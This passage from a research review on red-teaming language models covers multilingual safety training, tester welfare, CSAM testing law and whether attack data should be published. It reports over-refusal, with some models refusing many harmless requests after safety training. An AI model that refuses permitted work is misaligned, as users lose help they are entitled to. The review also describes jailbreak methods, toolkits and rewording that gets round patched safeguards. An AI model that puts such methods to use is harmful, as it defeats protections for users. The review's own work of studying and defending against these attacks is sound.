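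The quality of the examples can matter more than their number. In one Hindi study in the review, 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another study, researchers trained multilingual models to copy refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on the unfiltered refusals raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points, because some refusals were ambiguous.

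### Harmless requests that models refuse

A safer model may also refuse harmless requests more often, which researchers call over-refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* measures this with the harmless twins. The table shows results for four small open-weight models before repair, after supervised training and after a further round of DPO. The maths scores come from a test of school-level word problems.

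| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 50.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.8% → 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 75.6% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 67.9% → 68.5% |

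All four models became safer on this test but worse at maths. The researchers suspect that the ordinary training examples they mixed in partly caused the decline in maths. Both Apertus models refused fewer harmless requests than before, while Olmo refused seven times as many.

Whether Olmo's repair is worthwhile depends on how many requests are harmful and how many are harmless but sound similar. If there were 10,000 of each, the repair would prevent about 1,860 harmful replies and cause about 1,710 additional refusals of harmless requests. If there were 100,000 of the harmless kind instead, it would cause about 17,100 additional refusals while preventing the same number of harmful replies.

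Over-refusal may be lower than measured, because some of the requests labeled harmless are questionable. Safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked and 91% of the "harmful" ones. But on a separate over-refusal test, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, and the researchers considered only about a fifth of that test's requests harmful.

Safety doesn't require a model to over-refuse harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered almost none of the harmful translated requests but refused 32% to 45% of their harmless counterparts, depending on the test. Qwen3.5 27B was about equally safe and refused 3.5% of the harmless requests on one test and 17.0% on the other.

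Some newer methods try to limit side effects by changing only the parts of a model that matter most for safety. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that after such a repair, models refused about as many harmless requests as before. Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) describe a method that edits a small share of a model's parameters without retraining. It made attacks in low-resource languages less successful and hardly affected general reasoning.

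Counting refusals doesn't reveal every side effect of safety training. Dan and colleagues warn that training a model to avoid toxicity can also suppress dialect and the ways people talk about their own identity. For example, a chatbot that answers every question, but always in standard English and never in Singlish, would pass an over-refusal test.

### New languages and new attacks

Repairs can carry over to languages that were not in the training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports gains in those languages close to the gains in the 44 training languages. Transfer to Slovenian after English-only training was much weaker. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani found that safety transfers best between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, so a wider mix of training languages may help simply because it is more likely to include one related to the language left out.

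New attacks are harder for a model to resist than those it was trained to refuse. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a model to refuse Rainbow Teaming prompts, but it still failed 39% of the time when they reran the search for attacks. Good results on plain requests can also hide this weakness. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the released version of Apertus 1.5 answered 1.9% of harmful translated requests, but 24.6% of requests wrapped in known attack text.

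Learning to refuse dangerous requests also doesn't reliably make a model less toxic. The researchers tested their repaired models on PolygloToxicityPrompts, which contains no requests to refuse. Toxicity fell slightly in Olmo and Apertus 1.5 and rose slightly in Llama and the older Apertus. A red team that finds both problems would need to repair and retest them separately.

### The charge of security theatre

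Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that red-teaming can amount to security theatre, a show of caution that does little to reduce risk. They complained that organisations seldom state what a red team was looking for, how it worked or what anyone did about the findings. A company that says it has red-teamed its chatbot could mean months of expert attacks in 20 languages or one afternoon of questions in English.

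Research on languages other than English has some of the same gaps. Of the 43 studies reviewed in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, all published by June 2025, only 11 proposed any remedy. That count is weaker evidence about companies, since academics who find a fault in someone else's model usually can't repair it. Only 30% of the datasets were clearly described as including adversarial prompts.

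The best reply to the critique is that some red-teaming findings have changed models. Facebook used its workers' attacks to train the classifier that made BlenderBot safer, and OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2024, Microsoft's developers described a "break-fix" cycle for their Phi-3 models, in which they repeatedly collected safety data, trained the models and tested them.

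These examples don't show that such follow-up is normal, because companies choose which repairs to publish. Retests can also be too easy, since Facebook relied on fixed conversations and OpenAI on the same attacker it had used in training. Samvelyan and colleagues reported results for a new search as well as for familiar attacks. Publishing only the results for familiar attacks would be a good example of what Feffer and colleagues call theatre.

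## What ethical limits apply to testers and to the material they produce?

To find out whether a chatbot will write propaganda against an ethnic group, a tester has to write a request that sounds as if it came from someone who wants it. Content moderators also read a great deal of abuse, but they don't have to invent it. The work can harm testers, and the law may forbid them to produce some material, especially sexual images of children.

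### Playing the abuser

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls red-teaming "interactional labor". The tester plays a malicious user, imagines what harm the replies could do, documents them and starts again. Someone testing for racism may have to learn the coded vocabulary of white supremacists and use it in conversation until the model does too. If the test succeeds, the tester has caused the model to produce racist text.

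Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part in something harmful affects people differently from watching it. They draw on the idea of moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. In several studies, US veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each veteran had seen.

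Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can be stressful even though testers know they are harming nobody. They cite an experiment by Slater and colleagues, who repeated Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience with a virtual character. Participants gave her electric shocks when she made mistakes in a memory test. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, though less strongly when she communicated only by text. This setup is close to a red-teamer's situation, but stress during one session doesn't show that months of testing make people ill.

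There is little direct evidence about how the work affects red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues rely mainly on press accounts and on interviews with red-teamers by a different Zhang and colleagues. These testers described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. The better they were at the work, the worse they felt about themselves, and one content worker described the job as "scarring their brain for money". Interviews like these show that the harm occurs but not how common it is. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that there was little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still described such research as limited, including research on whether more severe content carries more risk.

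Research on content moderators is more advanced than research on red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which those who saw distressing content more often also reported more lasting distress. Red-teamers may face a similar risk because they also have to read the harmful content they find.

### How Anthropic protected its workers

Before their 2022 exercise, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had looked after moderators at large technology companies. On their advice, the researchers suggested that the 324 attackers take breaks, limit their time on the task and alternate it with less upsetting work. The researchers also gave the attackers warnings and let them choose their subjects. They estimated that workers could complete at least two sets of five conversations an hour. At $7.50 a set, this came to at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage.

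The researchers took more precautions for the smaller group who reviewed finished transcripts, because they considered this the riskier task. Reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it, and they shared a Slack channel with one another and the researchers. They were paid by the hour, which avoided the extra stress that quotas can cause.

Pendse and colleagues, by contrast, expect attacking to carry dangers that reading does not. Both views could be right. Anthropic's attackers wrote only about subjects they felt able to handle, while its reviewers had to read whatever the attackers had written. Control over the subject may matter as much as whether someone writes or reads the material.

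The researchers also sent the reviewers an optional survey that asked how strongly the task made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for both "ashamed" and "afraid", and 1.73 for "attentive". Several reviewers said they enjoyed the work.

These figures come from 49 responses by 15 reviewers, so they don't describe the 324 attackers. About the attackers, the paper reports only that surveys and informal feedback showed they enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. Even for the reviewers, a low average can hide a few bad experiences. An average of 0.31 over 49 responses totals about 15 points, which could mean 15 responses reporting slight upset or about four reporting severe upset. The researchers also sent the survey by hand through the Slack channel, and responses were sporadic. Reviewers who found the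 work unbearable may have left without answering, and those who hoped for more work had a reason to answer positively.

In its documentation, Anthropic describes the ethics review as informal and internal. The researchers read the literature, consulted experts and tried the task themselves, adjusting it as they went. That probably made the exercise safer, but the researchers who judged whether it was acceptable also needed the data. An independent ethics board, like those universities normally use for research on people, could have asked for changes or stopped the exercise.

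### Full-time and outsourced testers

Anthropic's protections worked largely by letting people avoid what upset them. That is harder for a full-time tester whose employer has assigned them to work on self-harm or terrorism content for six months. A skip button doesn't help much if the job is to read the transcript, and workers can follow advice to alternate with other tasks only if they have other tasks.

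Outsourced testers, including some interviewed for *Organization Matters*, may be worse off. Pendse and colleagues point out that many red-teamers are contractors who may lack health insurance that covers therapy. Many have also signed non-disclosure agreements, and they could lose the next contract if they complain about the work. Volunteers and crowdworkers get only the support organisers choose to offer. OpenAI's guidance on external red-teaming recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, but each company decides whether to follow it.

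Pendse and colleagues suggest protections from other jobs that involve distressing material:

- **Actors** step out of a role after a performance and talk about how it felt to play it. A tester could use a separate account for attacks and discuss each session with colleagues afterwards.
- **Social workers** do better with a mixed caseload, so managers could move testers between subjects.
- **Conflict photographers** treat distressing images like radiation and limit their exposure. They also learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines.

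A professional association or union could negotiate paid time for debriefings and arrange health insurance for testers who move between contracts. Non-disclosure agreements usually cover the weaknesses testers find but may not cover how the work makes them feel, so testers at different companies might be able to support one another.

These ideas are plausible, but they come from jobs that differ from red-teaming in important ways. Limiting exposure has the most support, given the survey of moderators. It is also among the more expensive measures, since the company has to hire more testers or accept fewer tests. Offering testers a meditation app instead does not reduce their exposure.

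### Asking people to write the insults aimed at them

People targeted by a stereotype often recognise it when others don't, as the testers in Singapore showed. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* argues that organisers should treat such people as experts by experience, not as crowdworkers recruited to enlarge a sample.

Some testers can recognise insults because they have been the target of them. A tester who knows which joke about a surname is a caste insult may know it from school. To test a chatbot, this person has to write the joke or lead the model towards it, and a successful test produces new versions of it. Any tester might feel guilty about writing the joke, but this one also belongs to the group it insults.

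Leaving these people out doesn't necessarily protect them, because they may meet the same insults later as ordinary users, without warning or pay. One compromise is for members of the group to decide what to test and judge a small sample of the replies, while other testers or an attacker model write most of the prompts. This would miss some attacks that only someone who knows the language well would think of, such as the false explanation of a Thai idiom. Members who want to write attacks should therefore be able to, as long as they can stop at any point without losing pay.

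A bonus for each successful attack would reward testers for thinking of the most hurtful things a machine could say about their own community. An hourly rate avoids this. If organisers need a tester's knowledge of a culture, they should pay as much as they would pay another specialist.

The problem is worse in low-resource languages, where an organiser may know only a few suitable speakers and ask the same people to write prompts, check translations and label replies. Their work is valuable because it is scarce, and a company could pay for it once and use it for years to train filters and attacker models.

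Testers' consent has to cover what happens to their data as well as the task itself. Anthropic told its workers that it might publish their transcripts without names, and they agreed. The published dataset identifies each attacker only by a number. Workers could contact the researchers with concerns, but Anthropic does not plan to update the dataset, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Removing names may protect people less in a small language community, where colleagues could recognise who wrote a remark.

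Anonymity also denies contributors credit. A linguist may want to be named as an author, while someone who wrote insults about their own religion may not, so organisers should let each person choose. Ownership of the data is harder to settle. A local university or community organisation could hold the data and license it, so that it could charge companies or refuse some uses. But its leaders might not speak for everyone the data describes. The older men running a language association, for example, might see no need to test for insults to young women.

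### When the test itself is a crime

A successful attack that tests for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can leave the tester with something that is illegal to make or possess, whereas for most other kinds of harm the result is an unpleasant text. The problem affects chatbots because many can now generate images. In January 2026, xAI's Grok caused an international scandal by making sexualised images of people without their consent, according to media coverage listed on Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page.

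In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on child pornography made without real children. Traverse Legal, a law firm, explains in *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* that Congress responded with section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which covers such images only if they are legally obscene. Prosecutors have since used it against a man accused of generating images of fictional children with Stable Diffusion, an open image model. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) also describes constitutional limits on prosecuting people for computer-generated images.

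These limits don't help testers much, because they can't know in advance what a model will produce or whether a court would find it obscene. Good intentions aren't a reliable defence either. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that no federal law protects companies or researchers who test whether models can generate this material. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possession, but that doesn't prevent a federal prosecution. In July 2026, *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing such material, still described prompting a model for it as a violation of US law.

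The uncertainty also discourages lawful work. Staff at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, told Mithani that they would do more red-teaming if they knew which parts were legal. When one of Thorn's own detection models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to store and review the material.

Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that would protect testers from prosecution. The Department of Justice could also promise not to prosecute them, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Some people fear that abusers would pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors, which would reduce that risk but leave most independent researchers unprotected.

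### Britain's authorised testers

The UK has decided to let the government approve testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported in November 2025 that technology companies and child-safety charities would be able to check models before release. The plan became part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026.

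Section 111 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State create a defence through regulations, which can cover only people they have authorised. The section does not itself make any test legal, so a tester needs both regulations that are in force and an authorisation before starting. The tests must investigate whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or whether someone could use it for that purpose.

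The defence can extend beyond images of children. The offences listed in section 112 include sharing intimate images of adults, publishing obscene material and possessing a manual on child abuse. The last two matter for language models because they can apply to text alone.

The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, require testers to pay fees and allow the government to suspend or withdraw permission. The UK government says in a policy paper that it left the details to regulations so that it could adapt them more easily. It also wants the option of fining authorised testers who seriously breach safety conditions. Ministers planned a group of experts to oversee the work, prevent leaks and support the researchers' well-being, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

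Section 72 makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a program designed or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, researchers who keep such a model to study it could be committing a crime. The section has defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence services and for the communications regulator Ofcom. A university researcher might argue that a study helped to prevent crime, but would be safer with an authorisation.

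### Testing without making the material

Where direct tests are illegal, companies can test a related legal scenario instead. In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), the Tech Coalition, an industry body, advises companies to have child-safety and legal experts decide which risks can be tested directly and which need such a substitute.

One substitute is to test separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can depict adult nudity. Thorn suggests that a model that can do both should count as capable of combining them. This test can reveal a risk, but passing it does not prove that a model is safe. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about an experiment in which researchers automatically removed about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children. The model could still produce a harmless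 combination, a child wearing glasses. Removing most of the relevant images may therefore not be enough.

Even a lawful test can produce illegal material by accident, so a company needs a procedure before it starts testing. US companies must report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The Tech Coalition has created a standard form that companies can use to tell NCMEC and the police that the material came from a test, with no suspect or victim of the usual kind. Without that label, investigators could waste time looking for an offender. NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2025, compared with 67,000 in 2024, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

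That press release describes a test, developed at MIT with Thorn, to find open image models that someone has adapted to make abuse material. The test never prompts the model or produces an image. People often adapt a model by adding a small set of parameters, called a LoRA adaptor, without retraining the rest. The researchers feed random numbers into the adapted model and record how the adaptor changes the calculations at several points inside it. They average these changes and compare the result with those of adaptors whose purpose is already known.

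The method identified every model in the test that had been adapted to produce CSAM. A hosting site could use it to screen uploads, but if only one in 1,000 new adaptors were made for abuse, even a 1% false-positive rate would produce about ten false alarms for every correct flag. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) warns that automated screening without clear policies and human oversight could become censorship.

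Another limit of the test is that it detects only whether someone has specialised a model for abuse, whereas a red team wants to know whether a determined user could get abuse material from an ordinary one. *Position* lists automatic assessment of whether a model can produce such material as an open problem. Current methods for checking whether a model was trained on illegal images rely on prompting it for such images, so the same law restricts them.

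### Who reads what the machines produce?

An attacker model can spare people from playing the abuser, but not from reading the results. It can make the reading worse, because reviewers see almost nothing but flagged replies, while a human attacker also sees failed attempts. Perez and colleagues' classifier flagged 18,444 replies. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take about 154 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

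Reviewers don't need to read all 18,444 flagged replies. A random sample of 400 would show what share are truly offensive to within about five percentage points. Reviewers could also read a few replies from each of the 100 groups into which Perez and colleagues sorted the questions, and look more closely only where something seemed new. Sampling will miss some rare harms, so each team has to decide how many hours of reading a rare finding is worth. People may not need to read the replies at all when a program can check for the harm, such as a leaked password.

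Automation helps least where the classifiers that judge replies are least reliable. If a classifier is unreliable in Igbo, someone who reads Igbo has to check its decisions, including many of the replies it passed as safe. An attacker model can write thousands of Igbo prompts overnight, but this doesn't increase the number of people available to read the replies.

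## Should attack methods and red-team data be published?

Publishing attack material, such as prompts, transcripts, tools and attacker models, makes it available to both defenders and abusers. This is called the dual-use problem. For example, a red team may have a list of prompts that reliably make a chatbot insult an ethnic group. A developer could train a filter on the list, and a researcher could use it to test other chatbots for the same fault, but someone who wants insults to post online could paste the same prompts into the chatbot.

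Publication can also spoil a test. If developers train a model on the published prompts, it may learn to refuse those and still fail on others.

### Anthropic's decision

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had to decide whether to publish their 38,961 attacks, and they listed the arguments on both sides in an appendix to their paper.

"Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms" supports publishing its attack data, partly to encourage red teams to routinely share what they learn so that everyone can fix failures sooner. Other researchers could use the data to build classifiers or automate attacks. Facebook had already published a smaller dataset, which seemed to be widely used. Few groups could afford to repeat the work, since the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000.

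Anthropic's researchers gave several reasons not to publish their red-team data. Someone could use it to train a deliberately harmful model or to attack products already in use. The transcripts could upset readers, and the automatic filter for personal information could have missed some. People might also pick out the nastiest examples and give Anthropic bad press.

The risk of bad press falls on the company rather than the public. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that most organisations have strong incentives not to publish red-team findings. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a company is withholding data to protect users or its own reputation.

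Before Anthropic published the red-team data, Ganguli and colleagues reviewed a sample of it and consulted academics and representatives of three companies that deployed language models. Those consulted generally thought that publishing would help on balance. Ganguli and colleagues still wrote that they had decided "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum.

They pointed to GPT-4chan as evidence that the risk of harmful models was real. An independent researcher had trained it in June 2022 on posts from a notoriously racist message board. The example also weakens the case for secrecy, because the researcher needed no red-team data to build a hateful model.

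Publication brought some of the expected benefits. For example, OpenAI's researchers used requests written for Anthropic when generating goals for their own attacker model. The harms are harder to trace because someone who privately trains an abusive model has no reason to announce it.

The list omitted the risk that other developers might copy flaws in the data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited a companion dataset in which Anthropic's workers had chosen between pairs of replies. More than 1,000 papers had cited the dataset, and developers had used it to train more than 200 models. The auditors read about 4,200 replies that workers had picked as the less harmful of two responses to an attack. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model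 had failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful.

The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appeared more often in the attack conversations than in the ordinary ones. Models that the auditors trained on the full dataset became more overcautious about some groups than others. Developers who downloaded the data could have passed these problems on to their own models, but outsiders could find them only because Anthropic had published the data.

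### Arguments for open, restricted and staged release

The case for openness comes largely from computer security. Leon Derczynski first released garak, a free toolkit for attacking language models, in June 2023, and NVIDIA now maintains it. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *garak* that a "probe" can send the target thousands of adversarial prompts, and a "detector" searches the replies for signs of failure. Optional "buffs" alter the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them. The program then writes a report and saves every prompt and reply that exposed a weakness.

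One probe uses an attacker model trained on successful attacks from Anthropic's dataset. In short conversations, the attacker drew toxic replies 26.7% of the time from Meta's OPT 6.7B and 2.9% from GPT-4. Anthropic released the data to make models safer, but it was also used to train an attacker, in this case for testing.

Derczynski and colleagues accept that their toolkit, garak, may at first help malicious users. They expect it to make language models safer overall, because people can report the weaknesses they find and because published attacks on ordinary software have led to research on defences. They also note that many security teams have little experience of testing AI and, without such a toolkit, depend on researchers to publish usable code.

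*ADVERSA* (2026) attacked commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI over several turns and withheld the prompts that worked. It argues that the general strategies were already in the literature, and that publishing the exact wording could help abusers without helping researchers enough to justify the risk.

Staged release gives different people different amounts of detail. MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI, used it for a benchmark of known attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful prompts, first unchanged and then rewritten using the attacks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

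The consortium published its method, the broad types of attack and an overall grade for each model. It withheld the prompts, templates, code and list of attacks used. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the complete records under controlled conditions.

Maple and colleagues argue that nobody can take back published results, so they judged each release by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. They asked how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the content had a lawful use, and whether abusers mainly lacked information or physical materials. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish results more detailed than an average across all the models.

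MLCommons reached a different decision for child sexual exploitation. Such content has no lawful purpose, but child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to abuse. MLCommons expects to publish these results once it can give reliable margins of error. The decision depended on who could use the results as well as on how bad the subject was.

MLCommons took its attacks from published research and community submissions, so a determined abuser could find many of them elsewhere. Withholding the list mainly slows abusers down. The stronger reason to withhold it seems to be that it keeps developers from training on the test.

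### What publication adds

A published attack matters less if abusers can get the same help from a model that rarely refuses. In September 2026, Scale AI sent 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks to six models, using 20 tactics to gain cooperation. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, report that the most permissive model, which was open-weight, gave specific offensive help 44% of the time. None of the closed models from leading developers reached 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. Scale sells red-teaming services and used a language model as the judge, but the gap is too large for small judging errors to explain.

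A new attack on a well-guarded chatbot adds little for a person who wants racist posts or a simple scam, because a permissive model will already produce them. It adds more if the guarded model can do something the permissive one can't, such as find a serious flaw in a company's network. The danger of publishing an attack therefore depends on the abilities it unlocks, and can't be judged only from how rarely other models refuse.

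Abusers also have plenty of published material already. *SoK* (2025) assembled a public dataset of 445,752 jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards) from 48 sources, mostly earlier research. Publishing another thousand familiar prompts would hardly help abusers, but publishing one new prompt that works on a widely used chatbot might.

Withholding only an attack's code may give limited protection. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes software that turns published papers into working attacks for testing.

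### Do abusers copy published attacks?

Some AI developers publish information about attacks on their models. In January 2025, Google published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a report on how state-backed hackers and others had used its Gemini chatbot. Computer Weekly reports that Google saw a "handful" of cases in which malicious users tried publicly known jailbreak prompts, with little effort to adapt them. One state-backed group copied prompts straight into Gemini. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, hacking groups from more than 20 countries had misused the chatbot, but Google found no new attack techniques. A handful of jailbreak attempts is few for misuse by groups from so many countries, although Google could count only the attempts it recognised.

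In 2026, Google Cloud described an "underground jailbreak ecosystem" of malicious services in illicit marketplaces. These services show demand for ways around safeguards, but they don't show that the sellers got their methods from red-team papers.

Many attack methods are shared on public forums and websites. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They came from 803 user accounts, most of which posted only one, but 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Secrecy among researchers would not have stopped these people, because they were sharing attacks with one another.

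For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) looked for jailbreaks in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They ran the prompts through another model and read the 1,200 that produced toxic replies. In a sample of about 19,700 prompts, they found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.3%. The true share could be higher, because they did not read the prompts that produced no toxic reply.

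A larger study of real conversations, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), found that jailbreak attempts were often no more complex than ordinary chats. This could mean that many abusers don't use elaborate published methods. But the study identified attempts by the toxicity of the user's messages, so it may have counted users who were merely rude and missed jailbreak attempts that were politely worded.

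None of these studies traces harm to a dataset or paper published by a red team, or measures how much abuse a particular publication caused. Chatbot companies could best measure this by searching their logs for the exact wording of published prompts and counting its uses before and after publication. Without such counts, claims that publication helps abusers or that it makes no difference are largely guesses.

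### How long attacks keep working

When a company fixes an ordinary software bug, the published attack usually stops working on every updated copy. Fixes to language models are less reliable because the same request can be worded in countless ways. Shen and colleagues found that after OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the forum prompts worked less than 10% of the time. The most effective ones still worked 47.7% of the time, and rewording a tenth of their text raised this to 85.7%. The update had evidently made many known prompts useless without removing the underlying weakness.

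Older attacks seem to work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they succeeded less often on newer ones, most clearly within the same model family. Safety training may not be the only reason for low success rates, because some smaller models failed to follow the attackers' complicated instructions. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one family of fixed attacks had almost no effect on two recent models, but the newest of the three models tested was the least robust. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that, on one test set, four earlier attacks failed completely against GPT-5.6 Sol, while the study's own method still partly worked after disclosure and model updates.

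A separate filter is quicker to repair than the model itself. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of labelled prompts from 2023 and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

The detector then retrained itself every week, adding new prompts to its training data and treating its own labels for them as correct. When set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts by mistake, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% without retraining. Having people label the new prompts worked no better.

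This method depends on attacks changing gradually, because the detector must already recognise most new jailbreaks. Otherwise, it will label them harmless and learn from those wrong labels. For unfamiliar attacks, the researchers built a second tool. When a prompt produces a toxic reply, the tool replaces the harmful request in it with ten others. If the model's answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the tool classifies the wording around the request as a reusable jailbreak. This tool missed more attacks overall than the retrained detector but caught some that the detector missed.

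The results probably make the task look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the test came from a simulation based on votes on a jailbreak-sharing website and used only 76 different prompts. The researchers also assumed that attackers would not change their wording to get past the detector.

A company that runs its own chatbot could respond to a published attack within a week or so if the attack resembles known ones. Nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so Maple and colleagues treat attacks on such models as especially risky to publish. But a short delay before publication does little to protect users of those models, because the downloaded copies will still be vulnerable when it ends.

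### Who loses when researchers withhold data?

Open data matters most to people who can't easily collect their own. Anyanwu and colleagues adapted many of their Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin prompts from four published English datasets, replacing general references with Nigerian institutions, ethnic groups and locally available materials. Half of the prompts about hate and abuse and a third of those about political manipulation started from existing data.

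The researchers could have managed without these datasets, since they wrote the rest of the prompts themselves. But they had few annotators and little money for running models, so writing every prompt themselves would have left less time for work that only native speakers could do.

Anthropic's release helped multilingual testing even more. Deng and colleagues took nearly all of MultiJail's requests from it, and Zhang and colleagues later reused those requests. If Anthropic had kept its data private, evidence about model safety in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese would probably have taken longer to appear.

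Data that is easy to reuse can also narrow what researchers test. Wan and colleagues found that 53 of 76 red-teaming papers used an existing list of harms, while only four proposed their own. The dataset those papers reused most was AdvBench, a set of English requests. Researchers can translate it again more easily than they can ask people in Lagos which insults worry them. Publishing prompts written by Yoruba speakers might correct this in a way that publishing more English attacks won't.

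Restricted access could shut out the same researchers. If an organisation shares data only with people it trusts, a small Nigerian team may miss out because it lacks the contacts or reputation of a large American laboratory. The organisation could make access fairer by publishing its criteria, answering applications by a deadline and accepting references from local universities or civil society groups.

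Publishing an attack carries risks for people whose language the developer's staff don't speak. If a team publishes a working attack in Yoruba, the developer may have no Yoruba-speaking staff to repair the filter, and Yoruba speakers could face the resulting abuse for longer than English speakers would.

Secrecy also makes findings harder to check. Maple and colleagues found that their language-model judges tended to flag safe replies as unsafe. An outsider who could read the replies might discover which models these errors affected most. MLCommons has let one organisation review how it implemented the attacks, but that organisation is a member of the consortium. An independent reviewer would provide stronger assurance.

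### What researchers released in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects have made very different choices. *AutoRed* generates adversarial prompts automatically, and the other projects in the table appear above.

| Project | Attack material | Access |
|---|---|---|
| garak, new version in September 2026 | Toolkit with ready-made attacks | Open to anyone |
| *SoK* | 445,752 jailbreak prompts | Open to anyone |
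| Piet and colleagues | About 3,900 dated jailbreaks | Open to anyone |
| Wan and colleagues | Replies to attacks, with judges' verdicts | For research use, with a content warning |
| *AutoRed* (2025) | Generated adversarial prompts | After agreeing to a responsible-use policy |
| *ADVERSA* | Attacks on commercial models | Successful prompts left out, full material on request |
| Maple and colleagues | Benchmark prompts, code and replies | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers |
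| Anyanwu and colleagues | 1,200 prompts in three languages | Planned for later |

The two open datasets consist largely of prompts that were already public, so releasing them added little risk. Piet and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for publishing. *ADVERSA* withheld more, and its prompts worked on commercial products. These few examples suggest that researchers are more cautious with new attacks on current models than with collections of old ones, which is sensible.

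A label such as "research use" can offer very little protection. A content warning prepares readers but doesn't restrict access. A usage agreement deters people who care about breaking it and may give the publisher grounds to act against violators, but it can't stop someone from passing on a copy. *AutoRed* gains more protection from its second measure, removing unsafe, highly sensitive and illegal content before release. Delaying release helps only if someone fixes the model in the meantime, and Anyanwu and colleagues give no safety reason for their delay.

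Researchers can publish some material from an exercise and hold back the rest. For example, a team that tested a chatbot in Yoruba could immediately publish its list of harms, labelling rules, success rates and the prompts the model refused. It could withhold the prompts that worked until the developer had received a report and had time to respond. If the model is open-weight and no repair is likely, the team has to weigh the value of a public test against the harm that the exact wording of those prompts could cause.

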